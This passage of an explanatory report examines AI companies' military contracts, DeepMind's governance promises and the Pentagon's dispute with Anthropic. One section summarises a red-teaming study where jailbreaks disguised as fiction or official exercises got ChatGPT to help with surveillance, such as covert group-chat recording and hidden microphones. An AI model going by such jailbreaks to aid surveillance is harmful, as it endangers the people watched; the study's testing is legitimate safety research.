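Under the veto term, Google has no right to block a lawful operation, and the government makes the initial decision about whether an operation is lawful. If Google disagreed with the Pentagon, it could complain, and perhaps sue or leave when the contract allows, but the operation would go ahead in the meantime.

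OpenAI may not have much more power in practice. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. Federal agreements known as "other transactions" don't have to include even that procedure. OpenAI says it could end the contract after a violation, but it would first have to learn of the violation, and ending the contract would not undo it.

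OpenAI relies more on what it calls its safety stack: the filters, classifiers and trained refusals that surround its model. It runs the model on cloud servers, not on drones or other devices, and involves its own security-cleared staff. If these measures work as OpenAI describes, they can stop a forbidden use before it happens, which a contract clause alone cannot do. But nobody outside has seen which provision takes precedence if the filters block a lawful use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped the government would tolerate the safety stack because the models were good.

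### The contract records and "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published records it had obtained by suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four contracts provide for a two-way exchange of information.

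An extract published by the AI Now Institute shows that the companies were also due to forecast the risks of their own future models for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, called this a conflict of interest. The records show that the companies' staff helped to adapt the product they sold to a military customer, and a usage policy for customers doesn't address that involvement.

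The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that an updated version of OpenAI's contract, in a section on what the company had to deliver, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" designed for national security and with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that both sides signed a version with the same number on 6 February.

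OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to the phrase. It says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract leaves it out. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said the document was not final. He promised the correct one without giving a date. The Pentagon says the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

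OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, which is consistent with Hegseth's memo. Whether OpenAI agreed remains unproven. If OpenAI did get the phrase removed, suppliers can still win some concessions in these negotiations. The version signed on 27 February, for use on classified networks, has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read The Intercept's account with some care, but the government lawyer's reversals are damaging either way.

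### Whether a model's refusals enforce a policy

The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to prioritise targets for drone strikes. It responds differently to requests for help with surveillance. In October 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reported a test in which researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada gave ChatGPT 110 such requests in seven categories, including camera networks, software for monitoring people, profiles of individuals, and disinformation.

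Fifty-five of the prompts asked in plain language for help. The other 55 were jailbreaks, which disguise a request, for instance as fiction or an official exercise, to get around a model's safeguards. Between March and May 2026, the researchers entered each prompt in a new session on the free website, without logging in. One person read every answer and judged whether it gave substantive help.

ChatGPT gave such help for 33 of the 55 plain requests, or 60%. When the researchers repeated the 22 failed requests with a short jailbreak text in front, eight more succeeded. ChatGPT also helped with 40 of the 55 jailbreak prompts. Leaving out the repeats, it helped with 73 of 110 prompts, or about two thirds.

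ChatGPT answered 11 of 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, the highest share of any category. It helped with only 8 of 18 requests about disinformation and censorship. Given one plain request, it wrote a program that silently records a Telegram group and ranks its most influential members. In another case, it declined to help identify political dissidents but then described how a surveillance system would do so.

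These figures do not estimate how often ChatGPT helps people spy, because the researchers developed their prompts by trial and error on ChatGPT itself and chose them to show a range of answers. Only one person judged the answers, though two AI models agreed with that person on between 84.5% and 95.5% of them. OpenAI does not disclose which model its website uses, so others cannot repeat the test exactly. The researchers also did not check whether the same information was easy to find with a search engine.

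More importantly, the judge recorded whether ChatGPT helped, not whether the help broke OpenAI's policy. OpenAI may allow help with some requests that had ordinary uses, such as a system to detect tired lorry drivers. But ChatGPT also gave specifications for hidden microphones in someone's flat, which few policies that restrict surveillance would allow.

The results are still good evidence that a provider cannot enforce a ban on surveillance through refusals alone. A request to match faces across 500 cameras looks like routine engineering, whereas a request to rank airstrike targets is plainly about killing. Research agents will probably also have trouble recognising surveillance requests, since linking records is part of their normal work.

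A provider that hosts its model can also ban users. Hussain reports that in February 2025 OpenAI banned users, apparently in China, who had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media. ChatGPT had already helped them with the code by then, and Hussain notes that little is known about whether OpenAI's automatic filters played any part in stopping them.

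## Charters, pledges and review boards at Google DeepMind, 2014 to 2026

Usage policies restrict customers, so a company that wants to restrict itself has to make promises about its own conduct. Few AI developers have made as many as DeepMind, the London laboratory behind AlphaFold. Google accepted a ban on military use of the laboratory's technology when it bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2018 DeepMind signed a pledge against autonomous weapons, and Google published principles that excluded weapons work. In April 2026 Google nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Google's management could rewrite or ignore most of the earlier promises, and no outsider had a practical way to enforce them.

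### Promises a company can make about itself

The main instruments differ in who can enforce them and in how easily the company can get out of them.

| Instrument | What it does | Who can enforce it | How the company can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale condition | A buyer agrees not to use the acquired technology in certain ways | The sellers, if they keep a right to sue | The sellers waive it or do not sue |
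| Public pledge | A company or its staff promise to avoid some kinds of work | Usually nobody, though critics can point to a breach | The signers ignore it |
| Published principles | Management lists work that it will refuse | Management | Management rewrites the list |
| Ethics board | Reviewers assess proposed work | The board, if its decisions bind management | Management overrules or dissolves it |
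| Non-profit control | A non-profit appoints the company's directors | The non-profit's board | The board approves the work |
| Public benefit charter | Directors weigh a named benefit alongside profit | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Directors and shareholders amend the charter |

Non-profit control looks like the strongest of these, because the people in charge need not answer to investors, but it keeps a company out of military work only if the non-profit objects to that work and can withstand the staff and investors who want it. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after nearly all the employees had threatened to leave. The non-profit still appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, which signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026.

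### What Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation

A Delaware public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or Discovery Loop, can name a scientific or technological benefit in its charter. Its directors must then balance that benefit against profit and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects, as a casebook on H2O, an online library of legal textbooks, explains. The law does not rank these three interests. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it.

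Very few people can challenge the directors' balancing in court. Delaware Statutes' *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* requires plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the shares between them. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is the smaller amount. At a private company worth $10 billion, roughly the valuation reported for Discovery Loop, a 2% stake would be worth about $200 million. The founders and the largest investors could sue. An employee with a few shares would need many other shareholders to join the suit, and a scientist or a civilian whom the company's work had harmed could not use this provision.

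The purpose is also easier to change than it used to be. A company once needed two-thirds of its voting shares to alter its stated benefit, under section 363, which the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists as covering votes on "certain amendments and mergers". Delaware repealed that rule in 2020. Now the board proposes an amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold.

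A charter that names "advancing science" as its benefit would not bar a defence contract. Plenty of military research advances science, and directors could argue that the income would pay for more civilian work. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation when it entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

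The charter would have to exclude such work explicitly, for example by stating that the company may not supply systems for weapons, targeting or human tracking. Delaware lets a company limit its business in this way, and any shareholder can ask a court to stop the company from exceeding the limit. The founders could also require a very large majority to remove the clause. No automated-science company is known to have done either, though few people outside these companies will have read their charters.

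### The 2014 sale condition

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis later shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, so DeepMind is a fair test of whether a reputation for science keeps a company out of military work. He has said that the agreement for Google's 2014 acquisition ruled out any military or intelligence use of technology "coming out of DeepMind" (quoted in Turner, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*).

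On paper, this was the broadest restriction DeepMind ever had. It covered all military and intelligence use, including work unrelated to weapons, and Google had accepted it in a contract. The founders were best placed to enforce it, but they had sold their shares and now worked for the company they would have had to sue. Neither side has published the clause, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had an end date or whether the founders agreed to waive it.

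Google made the condition harder to keep in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and giving the combined unit the job of building Gemini. Technology "coming out of DeepMind" now included a model that was central to Google's business and that Google wanted to sell to everyone. In an interview that Turner quotes, a journalist told Hassabis that militaries including those of the United States and Israel were buying DeepMind's technology and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis said he had not, but he defended working with governments and did not dispute the sales. The condition had evidently stopped working long before the 2026 agreement, though no one outside Google can say exactly when.

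Google had also promised an ethics board as part of the acquisition. It never published the members' names or any findings, so there is no evidence that the board restrained anything.

### Project Maven and the promises of 2018

In spring 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the Pentagon's Project Maven, and several resigned. In June Google said it would not renew its Maven contract, and a few days later it published its AI principles.

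A section of the principles headed "Applications we will not pursue" ruled out AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to injure them, and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The wording on weapons fits a missile's guidance system better than a general-purpose model, since injuring people is not the model's principal purpose even if an army uses it to choose targets. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

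Still, the principles had some effect while they lasted. That autumn Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published its pledge on lethal autonomous weapons in July 2018. More than 5,000 people have signed it, including Hassabis, Legg and Jeff Dean, and DeepMind signed as an organisation. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons, which the pledge describes as selecting and engaging targets without human intervention.

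The pledge was much narrower than the sale condition. DeepMind could have kept it and still sold an army a system for finding deserters, or software that proposes targets for an officer to approve. The pledge also did not appoint anyone to decide what counts as "support". That question became important in 2026, when Google sold a general-purpose model to a military that wanted to build autonomous weapons.

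In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on applying its AI principles. It dissolved the council about a week later, after more than 2,000 employees objected to one member's views on transgender people and immigrants. The council's role was only advisory, so it could not have stopped a contract even if it had lasted.

### The failed attempt at separate governance

DeepMind's founders did not want to rely on Google's goodwill, so they spent several years negotiating for a separate legal structure under a partly independent board. The board would have had a say in how the laboratory's most advanced systems were used. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused, and the talks had ended by 2021.

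Hassabis told his biographer that he had wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning safety would not depend on anyone's good intentions. He was mainly worried about very powerful AI, but a board with real authority could also have ruled on military contracts.

The plan for an independent board failed before the board was set up, mainly because of its timing. Before the sale, DeepMind's founders could have turned Google down or sold to someone else. Afterwards Google owned the company and paid for its staff and computers, so it had little reason to give up control. Founders of a science company who want an independent board would do better to create it before they take an investor's money.

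### The 2025 principles

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and a Google colleague, James Manyika, announced a new version of Google's AI principles that dropped the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Google's managers had written the original list under pressure from employees, and managers could delete it without a vote, advance notice or anyone else's consent.

When asked about the change, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that Google would still respect international law and human rights. Turner replies that Hassabis had announced the changes himself, and that the two statements therefore cannot both be true.

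Hassabis has a point about the test, since the 2018 principles also allowed risky work only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. But those principles ruled out certain work in advance, whatever managers thought of the benefits. Without the prohibitions, a manager who believes that a weapon would protect a democracy can approve it under the same test. Turner argues that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later.

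### The drone contest and the classified agreement

Google's internal review apparently stopped one weapons project after the company had removed its prohibitions. Google entered the same drone swarm contest as Anthropic, and the Pentagon advanced Google's proposal. Google withdrew on 11 February 2026, a few weeks after applying. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). At the time, Google gave a different reason, a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

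The ethics review was probably at least part of the reason for Google's decision. Google had already worked on the proposal and passed the first round, so a sudden shortage of staff is a slightly odd explanation. The official reasons could also be true, and the review need not have caused the decision just because it came first. If the review did contribute, it was stricter in this case than the practice at Anthropic, which applied despite having published limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic may have thought that its limits allowed a swarm under a person's spoken commands.

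The reviewers could judge the drone project because the contest named the product. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that in April Google amended an existing contract to make Gemini available on classified networks. This time the Pentagon did not have to name a product or say how it would use the model, beyond staying within the law. Turner asks how Google can weigh benefits against harms when it will not know what the harms are. When a customer buys a general-purpose model for any lawful purpose, a review board has no specific product or use to reject.

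By then the sale condition had lapsed in practice, Google had deleted the prohibitions, and the contract's wording on weapons and surveillance gave Google no veto. Only the pledge still applied, at least in words. Google's defenders can argue that signing a contract that fails to prohibit autonomous weapons does not amount to supporting those weapons. Turner answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He thinks the signatories should have explained why staying at Google was consistent with the pledge, said openly that they no longer held to it, or left.

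His reading of the pledge is reasonable but not the only one. Steelmakers also sell to armies that build autonomous weapons, and few people would say that every steelworker supports those weapons. Gemini is more closely connected to the weapons than steel is, because software that recognises objects and makes decisions makes a weapon autonomous. But a Google researcher who opposes the contract told Fortune that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. The pledge would have been more useful if it had specified how closely someone's work must be connected to a weapon to count as supporting it.

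### Why staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

The 2026 protest also started with an open letter, which asked Pichai to refuse classified work. More than 580 employees had signed it by the day before Google signed its Pentagon deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. About 1,000 had signed by early May, or about one in 190 of the roughly 190,000 people Google's parent company employed at the end of 2025. Roughly one in twenty employees had signed the Maven letter, based on the company's headcount of about 85,000 in early 2018.

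*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) collects explanations from current and former staff. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says that layoffs have weakened tech workers and that companies now hope AI can replace some of them. She adds that organising is harder because Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. A researcher at Google DeepMind says that some colleagues did not know about the letter because Google never clearly told them that it was negotiating the contract or had signed it.

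Google's choices had changed too. In 2018 it only had to let one contract expire to satisfy its staff. In 2026 it would have had to turn down the Pentagon weeks after the government punished Anthropic for doing so. Competitors including OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Google's managers could tell employees that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. They sent a memo saying that Google "proudly" works with the US military, and did not apologise.

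One of the smaller, earlier protests was a petition to Dean, which Turner wrote and about 250 employees signed in late February. It asked Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed their limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Turner thought that one person whose departure would badly damage Gemini could achieve more than a large group. He also lined up several senior employees who indicated that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in court, but Turner concludes from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave. That inference is shaky, because Pichai could have signed despite such a threat.

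In March the New York Times, quoted by Turner, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to depend on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018 after staff protests. The Google employees who signed the court brief for Anthropic added to this worry. A history of protest can therefore deter a military customer for a while, even when it doesn't persuade the company's managers. A visible record of refusing military work might also discourage some requests to a science company.

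### Resignations and the union drive

Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned at about the same time, saying that management had "lost its moral compass". Mayrhofer called the decision "unavoidable", according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). When Turner published his essay, he knew of nobody else who had left over the agreement, though press reports mention several resignations.

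The case of Sofia Liguori, an engineer who left in October, is particularly relevant to companies that do science. Biddle reports that she joined in 2023 to work on routing power through the electricity grid more efficiently. Then she learned about Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military and weapons manufacturers. The day after the news of the Pentagon agreement, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. Her own project stayed civilian throughout. In her resignation letter she wrote that in "a fantasy world" AI could help decarbonise grids, but not "this type of general purpose AI", so a company that built only grid software might have kept her.

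Resignations can embarrass a company and deprive it of skilled people, but they also remove the employees most likely to object to the next contract. Google has not changed the agreement since these departures.

Other employees want to stay and bargain. On 12 November 2026 the unions Unite and the Communication Workers Union asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). About 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would qualify. A union official accused management of treating earlier talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google DeepMind said it had listened to both sides and acted in good faith.

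In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) puts the number of employees at 1,200 and writes that a vote is coming soon. Concern about the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza prompted much of the campaign. The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially work on technology for automated killing or surveillance. In *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, Stan (2026) reports that Google has let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right of access.

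If the ballot succeeded, Britain's statutory procedure would require Google to negotiate with the recognised union only over pay, hours and holidays. Other subjects, such as a right to refuse projects, would be included only if Google agreed. Such a right would protect individual consciences better than it would limit the company, since Google could give the work to someone in California. It would limit Google only if so many people refused that it could not staff a project. In a company with 43 employees, three or four specialists refusing might be enough.

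### Hassabis's case for trust, and Turner's reply

After the talks on a separate structure failed, Hassabis came to think he had been asking for the wrong thing. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he told his biographer. He said a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He also thought a charter written years ahead would probably set the wrong limits, because nobody can foresee how the technology will develop. So he worked to earn the trust of Google's leaders, and expected that in return they would let him help decide each safety question as it came up.

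He defends military work partly by arguing that the world has become more dangerous and that people can no longer take it for granted that democratic values will win. He therefore believes that AI companies need to work with governments, and adds that doing so also lets them work with regulated fields such as health care and banking. A strict rule against all government security work might have kept DeepMind from helping a democracy under attack.

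Some of the evidence supports his doubts about boards. OpenAI's directors used their strongest power in 2023 when they fired the chief executive, but he returned within a week. Google dissolved its advisory council before it ever met. Rules written years ahead also become outdated. Google wrote its 2018 principles with drones and cameras in mind, and their phrase about a weapon's "principal purpose" fit chatbots poorly.

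Turner replies that an executive who takes part in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and worse incentives. An executive owns shares, has friends among his colleagues, and sees himself as part of the company. Turner also questions what Hassabis has achieved in that role, which he held during every one of these contracts. The April agreement made no binding concession to the employees who had objected. Turner grants that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but says the terms were close to the worst he had imagined.

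Nobody outside Google knows what Hassabis argued for in private, or whether he opposed the agreement at all. He may have thought it was right, in which case his influence did not fail and the employees had misjudged how he would use it. This is a serious weakness in relying on trust. Staff can learn what to expect from a written rule, but if they rely on trust in a leader, they have to guess his views and find out later whether they guessed correctly.

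Trust also depends on the same people staying in charge. In August 2026 Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily management of the laboratory, according to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). Hassabis may still have great influence, but employees who had relied on his judgement now work under Kavukcuoglu.

Hassabis and Turner agree more on rules that come from outside the company. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes Hassabis's July proposal that the US government set up a standards body for the most advanced AI, similar to the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Turner wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that managers can't quietly dissolve and, eventually, laws. A standards body inside the US government could restrain companies but would be poorly placed to restrain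 the Pentagon.

### The proposal for an institutional veto

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics reviews fail because the reviewers cannot say no. It proposes an "institutional veto", a formal power to stop the transfer or deployment of research when there is a credible risk that someone will turn it into a weapon. The veto would be limited to fixed triggers, including credible military integration, surveillance of marginalised groups and violations of international law. Decisions would be collective and open to appeal, and institutions could not punish people for objecting. It also proposes that communities that have suffered from surveillance or automated targeting hold votes equal to those of the technical experts.

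Most of the plan is for universities. A university could write a ban on military use into its licences, with annual reports and a right to audit. Funding agencies could require a veto committee as a condition of a grant, and websites that host models could attach machine-readable limits on use to them.

They support the plan with a small mathematical model. In the first part, responsibility weakens as it passes along a chain of organisations. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α<sup>n−1</sup>/n, where n is the number of organisations and α is the chance that each one coordinates with the next. With their default values of 6 and 0.95, the share is about 13%. With a veto, they set it to 100%. In the second part, competing institutions choose how much restraint to show, from 0 to 1, knowing that military funding rewards those who show less. The default values give a restraint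 of 0.15. With a veto, restraint equals whatever level the veto enforces. Because they assume that the veto works and calculate what would follow, the model is not evidence that a veto would work.

Historical precedents are more informative. Ethics committees for medical research can block a study before it begins, and American institutions that ignore them risk losing federal money. International inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material. Companies need a licence to export certain technologies, and deliberate violations can be punished with up to 20 years in prison. All three systems have prevented some harm, although Sahoo and colleagues note that the number of nuclear-armed states has risen from five to nine since the non-proliferation treaty took effect.

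But governments back all three. Sahoo and colleagues say their plan needs no new government authority, so it lacks much of what made the precedents effective. Military work is harder still, because the government that would normally enforce a veto is also the customer. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that funders such as DARPA, the Pentagon's own research agency, could make grants conditional on a veto. A company with $1.2 billion from private investors doesn't need such grants.

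The triggers would also need work. "Credible military integration" would rightly cover the April agreement, but could also cover a vaccine for soldiers or a battery for an army truck. The medical committees that the researchers cite have no say over how others later use a study's results, so they are a poor model for judging distant uses.

The central idea still addresses what went wrong at Google. The drone review suggests that people inside the company were willing to refuse a weapons project but had no power over a contract managers had decided to sign. A veto would have given them that power. But Pichai had already turned down a partly independent board, so he was unlikely to accept a stronger one.

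A new company could build a veto into its charter before it has much to lose. Its founders could issue a special share to an independent trust and require the trust's consent for any contract involving weapons, targeting or human tracking, and for any change to that rule. The trustees would need access to the contracts, money for lawyers and protection from dismissal. Investors might pay less for the company because it could not take some profitable work. The trust could stop the managers from volunteering for military work, but it could not release the company from a valid government order to do such work.

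## What governments can demand of a company that declines military work

Several of the US government's legal powers over companies that refuse military work also apply to companies that have never sold to the military. In March 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic's products from its systems because the company would not drop two limits on their use. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models under export law, which applies whether or not a company has a government contract. A science company with no military customers has less to fear from a Pentagon blacklist, but it has little extra protection against export controls or an order to supply its technology.

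### How the Anthropic dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for these agencies allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top-secret clearance while these limits applied. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

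In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance that AI makes possible. He also thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be.

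On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in his any-lawful-use memorandum, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Defense One (2026) explained that AI would now have to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general. The memorandum governs what the department buys, so it imposes no duty on companies that don't sell to the department.

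Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

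The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 4 March Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had called Anthropic "hostile" in his memo, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

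### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealings and one designation while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the other designation |
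| 27 August | District court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and set aside the designation it had suspended |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No later decision or settlement has turned up.

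The two courts disagreed partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The law before the California court covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the department had it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a later version. Lin concluded that officials had really acted to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had violated its right to free speech. She also held that no law allowed Hegseth to order military contractors to stop all business with the company.

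The law before the D.C. Circuit, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the person needs no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic trains each new version of Claude to behave in certain ways, and the judges thought the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using an old one forever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

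On this reading, an AI company could count as a security risk for openly training its model to refuse some requests. Nearly all large developers train their models this way, and a science company might do so to stop its system from designing poisons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage" and so should mean something deceptive.

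The Pentagon can currently bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them, but under the California ruling it can't make those contractors drop Anthropic from their other work.

Anthropic forecast that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but no measured figure for its losses is available. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries. Before the court stepped in, one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, so the dispute had already begun to affect civilian health work. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had since risen. Lin replied that her March order had prevented most of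 the harm, which is plausible but also means that nobody has observed the effect of the full ban.

### Elected officials or suppliers

Trump and Hegseth argued that the commander-in-chief, whom voters can remove, should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech executives". If every supplier set its own limits, an officer would have to know which lawful operations each program could be used for, and might discover a disagreement with a supplier in the middle of one. As evidence for this worry, Michael cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, which media reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had no objection to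 that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, states the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that takes the business and then keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. His version would let a science company refuse all Pentagon work, which it could not do if the government compelled it under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do to Anthropic.

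Amodei had also written that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The disagreement was about whether a seller may decline to supply its product for a particular purpose. The Pentagon could have bought another model, as Hegseth himself pointed out.

Restricting the military to "lawful use" also does not rule out large-scale surveillance of Americans. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", as quoted by WFMD, a Maryland radio station. But analysing purchased data about Americans is mostly legal, and AI can combine those records into detailed profiles that no team of analysts would have had time to compile. Congress could forbid this, and elected officials would then have made the decision. Until it does, an any-lawful-use clause leaves the decision to the agency that wants the data,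 and a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles. By the same reasoning, a company with worse judgement than Anthropic's could obstruct a policy that voters support, so this is a better argument for a right to decline work than for a say in how the military conducts an operation.

A further reply is that the government punished Anthropic rather than just changing suppliers. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. If it had only ended the contract, Anthropic would have lost one customer. But the designation marked Anthropic as a danger to the country, and Hegseth tried to use his ban to take away its other customers as well. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The effect on other companies is hard to measure, because those that give in quietly leave no record,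 but trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

The government has since added an ordinary commercial penalty, which affects only companies that have government contracts. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security, directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

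### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept an order that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill it before other customers' orders. This applies to any company capable of doing the work, even if it is not already a military supplier. The act defines national defence to include energy, space and critical infrastructure. Someone who wilfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Congress has to renew most of these powers periodically.

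In 2020 Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to obtain ventilators from General Motors, which was already preparing to make them. The act's best-known use on AI, the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order, was much milder and relied on its power to collect information from industry. Hegseth's threat appears to be the closest the government has come to using the act to take a model from an unwilling developer. The government never carried it out, and Lin thought it was hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was a danger to the supply chain.

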